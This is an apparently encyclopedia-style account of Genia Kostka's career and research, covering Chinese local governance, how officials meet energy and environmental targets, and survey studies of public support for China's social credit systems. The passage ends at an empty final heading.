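# Genia Kostka: from Chinese environmental governance to digital politics

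## Education, academic posts and first research on private business in central China

Genia Kostka is Professor of Chinese Politics at Freie Universität Berlin and heads its Institute of Chinese Studies. She studies how China's provinces, cities and counties use their powers and respond to the orders they receive. Her early publications deal with private business, energy and pollution. Since about 2018 she has increasingly studied the Chinese state's use of digital technology, especially social credit systems (government and commercial schemes that record, reward or punish the conduct of people and organisations) and facial recognition.

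Kostka's work on surveillance and artificial intelligence is related to her earlier research on county officials. Local governments in China run their own social credit systems, so understanding how such a system works in practice requires knowing how a local government works. Since 2020, the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, has supported her project on local experiments with data. In 2019, she won a planning grant to study relations between the state and business in AI, a topic close to that of her doctoral thesis ten years earlier.

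### Education and posts

The curriculum vitae in Freie Universität Berlin's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Genia Kostka* gives these dates:

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| September 1996 to June 1998 | Li Po Chun United World College, Hong Kong | International Baccalaureate |
| September 1998 to July 2001 | London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) | BSc in International Relations |
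| September 2001 to June 2003 | School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), Johns Hopkins University | MA in International Relations, specialising in international economics and international development |
| October 2005 to March 2010 | University of Oxford, Pembroke College | Doctorate in Development Studies |
| February 2010 to August 2014 | Frankfurt School of Finance and Management | Junior professor of Chinese Business Studies |
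| September 2014 to December 2016 | Hertie School of Governance, Berlin | Professor of Governance of Energy and Infrastructure |
| From January 2017 | Freie Universität Berlin | Professor of China Studies, with a focus on politics |

Kostka came to research on China through economics and development, the study of how poor places become richer, and none of Kostka's three degrees is in Chinese studies. The first publications reflect this background.

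The table omits two positions. Kostka worked as a strategic management consultant for McKinsey & Company in Berlin. When the Hertie School announced her appointment in 2014, it placed this job before the Frankfurt post but gave no dates. It also mentioned a professorial fellowship at the Research Center for Technological Innovation of Tsinghua University in Beijing. An older Chinese-language version of Freie Universität Berlin's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Genia Kostka* gives the fellowship a start date of January 2010, a month before the Frankfurt job began, and no end date.

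Kostka's three professorships had different purposes. At Frankfurt, a business school, she held a junior professorship, a German post for scholars early in their careers. It was in the economics department, at a centre for East-West business studies, and its subject was Chinese business. Her chair at the Hertie School, which teaches public policy, was supported by the Karl Schlecht Foundation and covered energy and infrastructure in general, with no mention of China in its title. For a few years much of her work was about Germany, including a 2015 database of large German infrastructure projects and a 2016 book on the same projects, edited with Jobst Fiedler. Her professorship at Freie Universität Berlin was again about China. The university's *Prof. Kostka newly appointed* (2017) describes a broad research focus on the processes, structures and actors in China's political, economic and social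 change. She stayed on at the Hertie School as a fellow.

### How the centre governs the localities

Nearly everything Kostka has written takes for granted a certain picture of Chinese government, and a reader new to it needs the main parts.

China has four levels of government below the national government in Beijing: provinces, municipalities (also called prefectures), counties and townships. Political scientists call these four levels the local state. Kostka and Zhou (2013), in *Government-business alliances in state capitalist economies*, add the village as a fifth level and use "state" to include the Communist Party as well as the administration. They describe the system as both authoritarian and decentralised. The Party keeps firm control of the leadership, while local governments hold more fiscal and administrative power than their counterparts in many other countries.

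Beijing steers this structure partly through five-year plans, which set the country's economic and social aims for the period. Provinces have to turn these aims into tasks and pass them to their municipalities, which pass them on to the counties, and so on down. Cadres, as officials in the Party and the government are called, take the tasks seriously because they are evaluated on them. Superiors one level up, rather than voters, score the performance of mayors and county Party secretaries and decide whether to promote them.

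Some items on the scorecard count far more than others. A hard target is a binding numerical goal on which an official's evaluation and promotion depend. For example, a province that must reach a certain figure by the end of a plan divides it among its municipalities, which divide their shares among their counties, and the results are checked at the end of the year. A county leader may also have instructions to improve rural health care or listen to residents, but can neglect these at much less risk because no figure is attached. Officials therefore concentrate on numerical targets, and especially on things an inspector can see. According to East Asia Forum's *Rural China's economic model limps on* (2014), the formal assessment of officials encourages local governments to put too much money into showcase infrastructure.

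Officials also have motives besides promotion. The East Asia Forum article describes county and township officials whose relatives and friends run and staff local service businesses, and who will spend their whole careers in their home county. A thriving local firm benefits them directly, whatever the scorecard measures. In a later article in *Modern China* (2015), Kostka and X. Yu examined why so few municipal Party secretaries rise from the county level. If so few rise that way, the hope of promotion should motivate a county's ordinary officials much less than it motivates the leaders whom superiors rotate through the county on the way to other posts.

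All this produces what researchers call the implementation gap, the difference between what the central government orders and what localities do. The gap can usually be explained without open defiance. An order may come without money, compete with a harder target, or be loose enough for officials to use it for what they already wanted to do. In *The multilevel politics of government business collaboration in China's rural poverty alleviation*, Liu and Wang studied two counties during a national campaign against poverty and found that the leading county and township officials preferred to pursue growth by attracting large enterprises. These officials treated the central government's call to reduce poverty as a reason to bring in big investors, which local leaders in China like to do anyway.

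There is also a more favourable account of this freedom. Economists have long named decentralisation and local governments among the key factors in China's growth, as De Podestá Gomes (2018) notes at the start of a critical review, *The mainstream economics interpretation of the local state and central-local relations*. Both accounts can be true, because a county government with the discretion to help a factory get land and credit can also go easy on it when applying environmental rules. Kostka's research began with local governments' role in growth and later moved to how they handle environmental rules.

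### The Oxford thesis and "Mobility and Agency"

Kostka's doctoral thesis, *Private sector development in central China: patterns, causes, and the role of local governments* (2010), examines where private firms had grown up, why they had done so there, and what local governments had to do with it.

Central China means the inland provinces between the coast and the far west, such as Anhui, Henan and Hubei. The boom that followed the market reforms of 1978 was strongest on the coast, so a study of the interior could show whether private business grew the same way there or needed different conditions.

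The thesis joined an older discussion about the role of local governments. Jean Oi's *The Role of the Local State* (1995) had compared local government to the head office of a business corporation, and stressed that local rather than central authorities assembled and coordinated this corporation. Oi considered institutions decisive, in particular whether those who had to carry out reform had both the capability and an incentive to pursue economic development. That argument leaves much open for research on private firms fifteen years later, because a county has less obvious reasons to help an independent entrepreneur than to promote enterprises it manages itself. Those reasons may well differ between a rich coastal county and a poor inland one. By 2012 the new literature on the private sector had grown enough for ten Brink to devote a review article to it, *Perspectives on the Development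 of the Private Business Sector in China* (2012).

Kostka wrote two book chapters during her doctoral years. "A property rights puzzle?", written with the economist Roger Sandilands and published in 2008, deals with the development of Chinese enterprises outside the state sector. The title refers to a well-known puzzle in economics. Economists generally expect private investment to need secure legal ownership, but Chinese firms grew fast without much of it. The second chapter, from 2009, is about private business in Anhui and the effect of "regional spillovers" from Jiangsu, the much richer coastal province next door. Spillovers are the benefits that cross a border when firms, money, workers or know-how move from one place to another. They matter for the thesis question because they offer a rival explanation. If private firms in Anhui did well mainly because Jiangsu was close, Anhui's own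 officials deserve less of the credit, and a comparison of local policies that ignored geography would get the causes wrong.

In January 2012 *The China Journal*, one of the main journals in the field, published Kostka's article "Mobility and agency: Private sector development in rural central China", on the same subject and region as her thesis. The article begins with China's growing inequality. It cites a World Bank report that the country's Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 (everybody has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), rose from 0.28 to 0.47 in the thirty years to 2009. Urban incomes had reached 3.3 times rural ones. In response, President Hu Jintao and Premier Wen Jiabao had made "inclusive growth", meaning growth that benefits all regions and income groups, central to the design of the twelfth five-year plan (2011–2015).

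This opening treats private business differently from the older debate about growth. Here, a small firm in a rural county matters because it might narrow the gap between people there and people in cities. The opening also runs into a problem from earlier Chinese policy, which is that "inclusive growth" is an aim without a numerical target for county officials.

### Firms that need the government

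Kostka's fullest account of business and local government in these years is an article with Jianghua Zhou, then at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. They examine how and why Chinese companies work with governments to sell to the rural poor, in ventures meant to both earn a profit and reduce poverty. The market was large. By the figures they use, 173 million people in China lived on less than $1.25 a day in 2005, and 395 million on less than $2.

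Existing research on such markets mostly assumed a free-market economy, in which a company chooses its partners and often picks a charity or other non-governmental organisation that knows the villages. Kostka and Zhou argue that this assumption does not hold in China. In rural areas, local governments control access to markets, finance and information, and state-owned banks and state-linked credit cooperatives dominate lending. Officials can give a favoured firm local knowledge and help it win residents' trust. Government-run associations often do the work that non-governmental organisations do elsewhere, such as teaching farmers better techniques.

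Between January 2008 and July 2011, they first gathered government documents, research reports and local newspaper articles on Chinese firms entering poor rural markets. They then chose three companies, China Mobile, Jiukang and Zhilian, to examine more closely. The study is based on 35 semi-structured interviews (with prepared questions and room to depart from them) with managers, employees, farmers and officials in Beijing, Guangxi and Jiangsu.

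Kostka and Zhou argue that partnerships do better when each side has something the other needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, and when their incentives stay aligned over time. The firm must offer a capability that serves a state policy aim, and the government must offer a resource the firm needs to operate in the villages. Some partnerships were closer to an obligation than a choice for the company, but Kostka and Zhou found that even these were not necessarily losing ventures. They concluded that business models adapted to state capitalism are much more likely to succeed in China than models built on free-market assumptions.

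The cases do not fully support that last conclusion. All three companies had formed partnerships with central and local governments, so comparing them can suggest why one partnership worked better than another, but it cannot show how much the partnership itself contributed. That would require a comparison with a firm that tried the same markets alone. Kostka and Zhou call the research exploratory, and they left out multinational companies because they wanted to study domestic firms. The description of officials as gatekeepers is better supported because it depends less on the comparison, and it was also the most useful part for Kostka's next work.

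Kostka turned from business to the environment in 2010, the first year of her post in Chinese business studies and well before the Hertie School put energy into her job title. *Details about Genia Kostka*, her page in the EconPapers index of economics papers, lists three Frankfurt School working papers for that year. One is about Chinese firms that enter the low-income market by partnering with governments. The other two are about the switch to methanol as a fuel and the way localities combine energy-efficiency policy with their own interests. She made the turn through research on firms, and two of her three working papers for 2011 are about companies. One covers what keeps small and medium-sized companies from saving energy, and the other covers the role of trust and social networks for companies that sell energy savings as a service. The third is about the career backgrounds of the people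 who led the provincial environmental protection bureaus, and how they got the job.

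## How Chinese local officials carry out energy and environmental policy

In 2006 the Chinese government made energy intensity, the energy an economy consumes per unit of output, a hard target. The eleventh five-year plan (2006–2010) called for cutting it by 20% from the 2005 level. Until then, planners had generally reserved hard targets for economic growth and social stability. Much of Kostka's environmental research examines how local officials responded to the energy target, which in many places threatened firms, jobs and tax income.

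### Bundling in Shanxi

This order was difficult to carry out in Shanxi, a northern province that depends on coal and heavy industry. *Local Energy Efficiency Policy Implementation in China* (Kostka and William Hobbs, 2012) draws on 53 interviews from June and July 2010, mostly with local officials and factory managers, in the provincial capital, five municipalities and eleven counties. Shanxi's target was 25%, compared with 20% nationally. Provincial leaders raised it further as they passed it down, because they expected some projects to fail and national inspectors to discount some of the savings. In one municipality, the county targets generally ranged from 27% to 30%.

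County governments had few means of enforcing such figures. Usually one or two people in a county's Economic Commission, the office responsible for industry, handled energy efficiency, and they knew too little about each industry to check what the factories reported. Money was also short. A municipal official counted around 250 industrial upgrades between 2007 and 2009, and only the 44 largest received a subsidy, which covered 20% to 30% of the initial investment on average. Officials could tell the utilities to cut off a factory's water and power, but the legal basis was weak and firms could resist.

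Kostka and Hobbs found that officials got around these problems by bundling, their term for tying a central policy to a more pressing local policy or to the interests of powerful local groups. In interest bundling, officials reward a firm for saving energy with something it wants, which depends on who owns it. The manager of a state-owned enterprise belongs to the same career system as the officials and may hope for a government post. Managers in Shanxi all knew that the former head of Taiyuan Iron and Steel had become deputy governor after making the company more efficient. A private owner cares more about land, permission to expand, and loans. Local banks tend to lend as the mayor and the Party secretary wish. Kostka and Hobbs compare interest bundling to logrolling, the trading of votes among American legislators, but in China the trade mostly happens after Beijing has made the policy.

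In policy bundling, officials combine the energy target with another campaign. Before the 2008 Olympics, they asked small plants to close and gave the Games as the reason, knowing that the new energy rules would let them keep the plants shut. The owners learned this afterwards. Officials also had to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, so they closed small cement and steel works first, which helped with both targets.

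Officials also presented closures as industrial upgrading, a shift of production from small, backward plants to large, modern ones. Kostka and Hobbs call this kind of presentation framing. One county official said that 15 of 37 coke plants had closed but that large producers had added more capacity than the county lost. Another had closed 30 small plants with 20 to 30 workers each, and stressed that this hardly affected the local economy. Workers in such plants were generally rural migrants, whom the employment statistics leave out. The coke example also shows a weakness in the target. Because intensity is a ratio, a county can meet its target while burning more coal than before if its output grows faster than its coal use.

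In one county, leaders realised by early 2010 that a single new coal power plant would make them miss their target. They needed the plant's income, so the county government required it and other heavy energy users to close in rotation for several months at the end of the year, which officials call "sleeping management". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a county uses 100 units of energy to produce 100 units of output, so its energy intensity is 1, and its heaviest users account for 40 units of the energy but only 10 of the output. Closing each of them for a quarter of the year removes 10 units of energy and 2.5 units of output. Intensity falls to 90 divided by 97.5, or about 0.92, a cut of nearly 8% without any new equipment. Once the plants run for a full year again, intensity returns to 1.

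Kostka and Hobbs treat the rotation as a compromise between the target and the local economy. However, the interviews ended in July, before the closures were due, so they record what the county's leaders hoped to achieve. The case also fits poorly with the article's conclusion that Shanxi, by bundling early, largely avoided the harsh last-minute measures of other regions. Shutting factories in turn is still a last-minute measure, though much milder than those in one county in neighbouring Hebei, where the government cut off power to homes and villages and a hospital had to close once every four days.

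Shanxi has many large plants to bargain with and many small ones to close, so bundling may be easier there than in a province with neither. The 53 interviews can show how a bargain works, but they cannot establish how often bundling happened or how much energy it saved, and the officials and managers had reasons to describe their own bargains as sensible. Shanxi's success was also less clear than it looked in 2010, when provincial reports had it on track to reach 25%. Kostka and Goron report in *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* (2020) that the province asked for its target to be lowered to 22%.

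### Officials who soon move on

Two years later Kostka took a harsher view of sleeping management. In *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?*, Eaton and Kostka (2014) count it among the low-quality methods that meet a target while putting off the real problem. They argue that officials choose such methods because they expect to have left by the time the consequences appear.

Eaton and Kostka spent five months in Shanxi in 2010 and 2011 and two months in Hunan and Shandong in 2012. They conducted 89 interviews, 45 of them in Shanxi, and compiled the careers of 898 former municipal Party secretaries whose appointments fell between 1993 and 2011. The prescribed term is five years, but the average secretary stayed 3.8 years, and 23% stayed two years or less. The average fell from 4.2 years in the 1990s to 3.3 years between 2002 and 2011. Part of this fall may be an artefact of the sample,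 because a secretary who took office in 2009 would be on a list of former secretaries only after leaving early. Even so, most secretaries almost certainly left before completing five years.

Beijing moves officials around because a Party secretary without roots in a place is less likely to side with it against the centre. Eaton and Kostka also found practical benefits for environmental policy, which often needs more than ten departments to work together. In one Shanxi county, the head of the environmental protection bureau had previously worked in the coal bureau, knew the mine owners and could get the two offices to cooperate. Officials who move between regions bring ideas with them, and those who have worked in Beijing bring contacts. A former Commerce Ministry official who was posted to a Zhejiang municipality as vice-mayor used such contacts to speed up its application to become a "model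 environmental city". This is weaker evidence of a benefit to environmental policy than the Shanxi case, since the vice-mayor obtained a quicker decision on a title and access to more funding.

The problems come from leaders' short time horizons. Many leaders planted trees, which show results within a term, but delayed restructuring local industry, which can take a decade. In a Shandong county, the head of the environmental protection bureau objected to a plan for a sewage plant in every town. Expanding the existing plant and its pipes would have cost less, but a plant for each town sounded better to superiors, and the next leaders would have to pay the bills. New leaders also tend to stop their predecessors' projects to claim credit for their own.

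Eaton and Kostka borrow the political economist Mancur Olson's distinction between roving bandits, who take all they can and move on, and stationary bandits, who take less so that their victims keep producing. In Datong, a coal city in northern Shanxi, a city official said earlier leaders had used the place as a springboard, taking bribes from mine owners and using the money to buy promotions. Leaders there stayed 2.9 years on average and did little about the city's dependence on coal, even as the coal ran out.

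In Xiaoyi county, by contrast, recent Party secretaries had served 8.3 years on average and mayors 6.2, roughly twice as long as their counterparts in the same municipality. After seven years of work, Xiaoyi's leaders won the county a national designation in 2009 as an experimental city for economies that had exhausted their resources, along with 200 million yuan. They also persuaded coal companies to invest in other businesses. The long terms may have contributed to these results, but the causation could also run the other way, since superiors may leave successful leaders where they are.

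Geng Yanbo, who became mayor of Datong in 2008, took on the restructuring that his predecessors had avoided, even though he was an outsider with a limited term. He had reportedly insisted on at least five years in Datong as a condition of taking the job. He halted illegal building projects, consolidated the coal industry and began to rebuild the city around tourism. But his haste was expensive, and the projects might eventually cost 50 billion yuan, in a city whose revenue in 2010 was 14 billion. Much of the money came from land sales and bank loans.

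Authoritarian environmentalism is the idea that a non-democratic state can protect the environment quickly by concentrating authority and limiting public participation. Its supporters argue that leaders who never face voters can impose burdens now for benefits decades away. Eaton and Kostka reply that, whatever the national leadership wants, the local officials who carry out its policies have only three or four years to impress their superiors. This is a good objection to one supposed advantage of authoritarian rule, but the study doesn't show whether democracies do better, because it includes no democratic cases and an elected mayor may have just as short a time horizon.

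### What binding targets can and cannot do

At the Hertie School, Kostka also studied how results differed from plans in large German infrastructure projects, the subject of the 2015 database and the 2016 book. Freie Universität Berlin also lists a chapter on managing risk over a project's life cycle, written for a 2016 report by the Hertie School and the OECD, and *The Governance of Infrastructure* (2017), which she edited with Wegrich and Hammerschmidt. She later returned to China with the same subject in a 2020 article with Rabe and Habich-Sobiegalla, which compares how well Chinese transport and energy projects kept to their planned costs.

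During her Hertie years, Kostka also published her most general account of environmental targets, *Command without control* (2016). It starts from the standard distinction between command and control, where a government sets requirements and enforces them, and market-based instruments, such as emissions trading, which put a price on pollution. Kostka argues that China had command without control. Beijing set the targets but lacked strong control over how localities met them and over the monitoring of results, and no independent agency checked the figures.

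In an earlier working paper, *China's evolving green planning system* (2013), however, Kostka had argued that the targets work as signals and had moved ecological issues onto the core agendas of local governments. Binding targets can also get officials to enforce rules strictly. They suit what Kostka calls "first-generation" environmental problems, where sources of pollution are easy to identify and results are easy to verify.

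Local officials have more trouble carrying out policy when a problem lacks these features. *Barriers to the Implementation of Environmental Policies at the Local Level* (Kostka 2014), a World Bank paper based on more than 190 interviews in five provinces, gives many examples. Inspectors can check forest cover with positioning technology, but they can calculate energy intensity in several ways, all of which depend on economic data that are often unreliable at county level. Four counties share Dongjiang Lake in Hunan, and one of them is too poor to close its mines, so separate county targets cannot protect the lake. In the mining municipality of Chenzhou, non-ferrous metal pollution was the most urgent problem, but no binding target covered it until the Twelfth Five-Year Plan.

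Officials also learned to use the timing of the five-year plans to their advantage. One locality in Hunan cut its water pollution by more than the eleventh plan required, but reported only the minimum and saved the rest for the next plan. Nationally, energy intensity had fallen by just 14.4% by the end of 2009, which explains the rush of 2010. The final official figure was 19.1%, just short of the target. The following year many places went back to business as usual, and some tried to attract new companies, because faster economic growth also lowers energy intensity.

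Kostka, Xun Cao and Xu Xu studied air pollution rather than targets in their 2019 article *Environmental Political Business Cycles*. A political business cycle is a rise and fall in economic activity that follows the political calendar, such as a boom before an election. The article treats pollution in Chinese prefectures as such a cycle, focusing on PM2.5, the fine particles that cause much of the harm from smog. This is a useful complement to the interviews because it examines pollution across prefectures instead of relying on officials' accounts of their own conduct.

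The strongest evidence in favour of the target system concerns sulphur dioxide. Yuan Xu describes how China's emissions rose quickly with economic growth, then fell to their lowest level in at least four decades under a model in which the central government set the goals and localities decided how to reach them. Kostka and Goron report an official cut of 14.29% under the eleventh plan, against a target of 10%. Much sulphur dioxide comes out of identifiable smokestacks, so this success fits Kostka's argument about first-generation problems. But it rules out a broader reading of her title, that Beijing's targets never produce large improvements.

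### Stronger control from Beijing

If local officials are the problem, tighter central control should help. Xi Jinping took over the Party leadership in 2012 and has moved power back to the centre, which gave Kostka and others a chance to test whether central control helps. *Central–Local Relations* (Kostka and Nahm 2017) introduces a collection of studies that grew out of a 2015 workshop organised by Brown University and the Hertie School. Kostka's co-author, Jonas Nahm of Johns Hopkins University, studies China's wind and solar industries.

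Kostka and Nahm conclude that recentralisation helps in some cases and does little in others. In the collection, Van Rooij and colleagues found that central pressure improved enforcement in richer localities but changed little in poorer ones, where economic interests still outweighed environmental ones. Xuehua Zhang studied a programme in which central inspectors verified local pollution data. False reporting fell, but the inspections required a lot of staff and money, and local bureaus focused on producing figures that would pass inspection.

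The collection also questions an assumption behind much of the earlier research, including Kostka's own, that the centre wants a clean environment and local officials get in the way. In another of its articles, Eaton and Kostka examined companies owned by the central government. Beijing had direct authority over them but tacitly let them break pollution rules for the sake of growth and profit. Nahm found that weak control did some good in the wind and solar industries, where firms used subsidies meant for purely domestic technology to work with foreign partners and became competitive in ways that planners had not foreseen. Even a willing centre may lack information or staff, and Kostka and Nahm liken China's administration to a dinosaur "with a tiny brain and a big body".

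With Coraline Goron, Kostka then studied who bears the burden of the targets. They used policy documents, 58 interviews from 2012 in one municipality each in Hunan, Jiangsu and Shandong, and two more interviews from 2019. In the twelfth plan, 22 of 31 provinces received energy and carbon targets within one percentage point of the national figure, despite large differences in wealth and industry. In the thirteenth plan (2016–2020), Shandong gave the rural municipality of Heze a target of 17% and coastal Qingdao 16%, although Qingdao's income per person was five times higher. Local officials often lacked the data to set better targets, and by keeping them nearly uniform they avoided a fight over who should do more.

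Kostka and Goron also show that hard targets were less binding than the official language implied. Xinjiang cut its energy intensity by 8.9% instead of 20% in the eleventh plan, and the authorities left the region out of the final evaluation. Other provinces bargained. Officials who did well risked a higher target the next time, which they called "whipping the fast ox". This weakens part of the Shanxi study's account, in which officials bundle because they have to meet their targets. Some officials, or at least their provinces, could evidently miss a target without serious consequences.

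From December 2015, Beijing sent inspection teams into every province. They bypassed intermediate levels of government and looked for violations regardless of local economic conditions. Before a follow-up visit in 2018, Hunan punished 167 officials, detained nearly 200 people and closed 3,734 polluting companies. Kostka and Goron acknowledge that the teams dealt with many long-standing problems for the first time. But the teams did not coordinate their work with the target system, and may have drawn staff and money away from less prominent aims such as cutting carbon dioxide. In the winter of 2017, a ban on burning coal affected peasants in Hebei.

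*Blunt force regulation and bureaucratic control* suggests a reason why a powerful state would use such expensive methods, and it fits Kostka's findings well. Where institutions are too weak to hold officials to account, forcing a factory to close leaves fewer steps at which those officials can evade an order. On this view, the closures are partly a way to control the bureaucracy, and their severity is a sign that the state's control is weak. Xiang and Lo (2024), in *Authoritarian environmentalism 2.0*, revise the older theory in another direction. They argue that the centralising state has absorbed some public participation and market tools, including emissions trading, and uses them to strengthen its own control.

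Later events in Jiangsu suggest that the difficulties Kostka described in 2016 outlasted these changes. In 2020 Beijing began enforcing its energy targets more strictly, using a new system of warnings. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Pathways Towards a Just Transition to Carbon Neutrality in China* reports that after Jiangsu received a "red warning", there were power cuts across the province, including in municipalities that had met their targets.

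## The move to digital technology and the social credit survey

Kostka's environmental studies repeatedly dealt with figures that officials could not check. In 2018 she began publishing on technologies that could give the Chinese state far more data about both individuals and companies.

Kostka's older Chinese-language profile at Freie Universität Berlin dates from the middle of this change. The biography describes Kostka's interests as energy, environmental politics and political economy, and the list of journal articles, which runs to 2018, includes nothing on digital technology. But digital transformation comes first among the main research areas. The current projects include two workshops from 2018, one on China's digital transformation in general and one in May on data, technology and environmental governance. They also include a project on social credit systems, with a finished paper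 on why the public accepts them. Kostka was still working on the older subjects too. The DFG, Germany's main public research funder, was supporting two projects from 2018 to 2021, one on infrastructure and one on competition and cooperation between jurisdictions.

Two years later, a journal issue combined the two subjects. In its introduction, *Information, technology, and digitalization in China's environmental governance*, Kostka, Zhang and Shin (2020) note that research on the topic had drawn mostly on advanced democracies. They argue that many of that research's predictions about the effects of data and new technology had not come true in China.

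Several people worked with Kostka on both subjects. Kyoung Shin had written with her about companies that sell energy savings, and Xuehua Zhang had contributed the study of pollution inspections to the 2017 collection on central-local relations. Xun Cao and Xu Xu, her co-authors on the PM2.5 article, also researched social credit with her. Sabrina Habich-Sobiegalla, who worked with her on the costs of infrastructure projects, later studied contact-tracing apps with her.

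### How social credit works

Social credit began because Chinese lenders, as Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg explain in *What do young Chinese think about social credit?* (2020), had few records showing which customers repaid their debts. The government soon extended the idea to many kinds of conduct it considered antisocial. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build a nationwide system by 2020. The result was many separate measures and pilot projects.

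City governments run some of China's social credit systems. There were 43 municipal pilots by 2018, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre. Most were platforms for sharing data between government offices and made little use of advanced algorithms. Cities publish "redlists" of people and firms to reward and "blacklists" of those to punish. People on a blacklist can lose access to trains, loans, good schools or government jobs. At least ten local governments had also included rules for punishing petitioners and protesters in their systems.

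The commercial schemes are voluntary. The best known is Sesame Credit, from Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Financial. In Good Authority's *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?* (2019), Kostka likens it to a loyalty scheme, in which a high score brings cheaper loans, easier access to shared bikes and cars, and faster visa applications for some countries. The app also shows users their friends' scores, and Kostka thinks competition between friends partly explains why so many people sign up. A Chinese respondent asked about "social credit" may therefore think of a phone app with discounts or a court blacklist, or may have no definite idea of what the term means.

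### The 2018 survey

Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users about social credit systems between February and April 2018. Freie Universität Berlin announced the results that July, and the full article, *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (Kostka, 2019), appeared in *New Media & Society*.

*Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka 2023) describes how the survey firm used river sampling, which recruits people while they are using apps and mobile websites instead of drawing names from a fixed list. Users saw the survey on "offer walls", pages that promise small rewards such as vouchers or extra features for completing a task, and did not know the topic before they agreed to take part. Quotas for age, gender and region kept the sample close to the online population. Responses from underrepresented groups were then given more weight, up to a maximum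 of 2. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, which accounts for chance variation but not for any systematic bias in the sample.

About 80% of respondents approved of social credit systems, and roughly half of all respondents approved strongly. 19% were neutral, and only about 1%, or 30 people, disapproved. Approval was highest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents, although Kostka had expected well-informed city dwellers to worry most about privacy.

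Kostka explains the popularity of social credit first by its benefits. Prosperous city dwellers have the most use for hotel check-ins without queues and rentals without deposits. They also saw social credit as a way to make up for weak regulation. *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, her article for MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, gives the example of Honest Shanghai, a city app on which people can check whether a restaurant obeys food safety rules. Some 72% of respondents said a company's social credit assessment influenced what they bought. Interviewees worried little about surveillance, since many assumed that the security services could already access such data.

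Low social trust is the other part of the explanation. In the survey, 76% of respondents called the lack of trust in Chinese society a problem, and many hoped that social credit would expose swindlers and polluting firms. When Kostka asked who should run a national system, 59% chose the central government, 9% chose local governments, and fewer than 2% wanted private companies to run it alone. The pilots, however, were run by local officials, whom respondents trusted less than the central government.

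Kostka's later analysis of the same data supports the argument about regulation. People who thought social credit did not help make companies obey the rules had about nine times the odds of disapproving of it. Only 30 people disapproved, so the figure is very imprecise, though the direction of the association is plausible.

Chuncheng Liu's findings make the benefits argument harder to defend. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* summarises Liu's online survey of 1,173 city residents, conducted in early 2020. Like Kostka, Liu found more support among people with higher incomes and more education. But people who had used commercial credit schemes generally did not support social credit surveillance and punishment. If discounts and quick check-ins produced approval, these users should have been among the strongest supporters. Both results could hold if people like the commercial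 apps but don't want the state to score them, since Liu asked only about state systems. In that case, though, the benefits of Sesame Credit explain little about support for government blacklists. Liu suggests that well-off people approve because the punishments fall mostly on others.

Liu also found that members of the Communist Party and people with relatives in government or political institutions were less supportive than others. The proposed reason is that people with middling ties to the state face extra scrutiny but lack the power to avoid it.

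Asking about particular measures also revealed more variation in support than asking one overall question. In Liu's survey, 75% supported recording misbehaviour on trains and 49% recording protests or petitions. About 78% would bar people with poor records from the civil service, but only 42% would bar those people's children from private schools.

### What people know about the systems

Most of Kostka's respondents must have had only a vague idea of the government systems. More than 80% used a commercial scheme. Although 43% lived in a place with a government pilot, only 7% said they were part of one, and even in those places only 11% knew about the pilot. These figures imply that around a third of the people who reported being in a pilot lived somewhere without a known one, so some of them were probably mistaken. Kostka took the low awareness as a sign that the pilots were less advanced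 than showcases such as Rongcheng, a city in Shandong that has scored its residents since 2014. The low awareness also means that the 80% approval partly reflected support for a planned system.

In *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, a 2020 FES article, Kostka reports that nearly all the people who knew they were in a pilot had changed their behaviour in at least one respect, for example by volunteering or donating more. Of all respondents, 17% had ended online friendships because of social credit, and almost one in five had changed what they posted. Her tone is more critical here than in the academic article, and she calls the use of citizens' personal data "an important step toward social control of the population".

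Rieger and colleagues tested how much approval depended on not knowing the details. Between December 2018 and April 2019 they described four actual projects to 215 students at three mainland universities. One used cameras and facial recognition to fine traffic offenders automatically. Another played a message telling callers that the person they were phoning was on a blacklist for not paying a debt. Between 41% and 57% of the students liked each project, far fewer than the 80% who approved in Kostka's survey. The groups were too different to compare directly, but the lower figures suggest that people are less approving when asked about specific projects.

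The mainland students then read about possible benefits and dangers and judged one of the projects, a general score that would decide a person's privileges, a second time. Their approval fell from 53% to 29%. Students in Taiwan who read the same information did not change their minds, and German students became slightly more favourable, so the drop is unlikely to have come simply from asking twice. The mainland students had probably learned something new, and 30% said they had never come across such measures in the media.

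In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao examined the same possibility with a proper control group. In 2019 they randomly assigned 750 students at elite universities in the east, north and west of China to four groups. One group received no extra information about what social credit does. Another read about its use in keeping order, such as punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. A third read about its use in political repression, such as punishing someone who had criticised the government, and the fourth read about both.

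Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Reading about repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points, while reading about social order did not raise it, which may be because the students already knew the case for order well. Even after the drop, average support would be well above the middle of the scale, so ignorance of repression can account for only part of the approval.

In a national online survey of 2,028 people, the three researchers also found that support for social credit was higher among those who had learned about it from state media. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who already trust the government may choose its media. But the coverage was one-sided. Of 646 reports in the three most important state outlets, only 2.8% were negative, and only one sentence in one report mentioned possible political repression.

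Later research on how social credit is presented helps to explain what people object to. In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) showed 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese presentation of the system. Support was lower among those shown the Western version, but only when they also read that the system monitored social behaviour, not when they read that it monitored finances. On this evidence, foreign criticism does little to reduce support for social credit when people see it as a credit rating.

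Steinhardt and Göbel (2026), in *Protecting society from itself*, examined what Chinese people could read on the social media platform Weibo. They hand-coded more than 1,500 of almost 72,500 posts from 2014 to 2021. State-affiliated accounts often used reports of fraud or rude behaviour to argue that society had lost its norms and needed surveillance. Posts about fraud and punishment drew more reactions than other posts, and private accounts repeated the state accounts' message to some extent. Few posts criticised privacy problems or control, and systematic deletion after publication did not explain why. The distrust that Kostka found in 2018 may be genuine, but state accounts were also encouraging it.

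### Whether people say what they think

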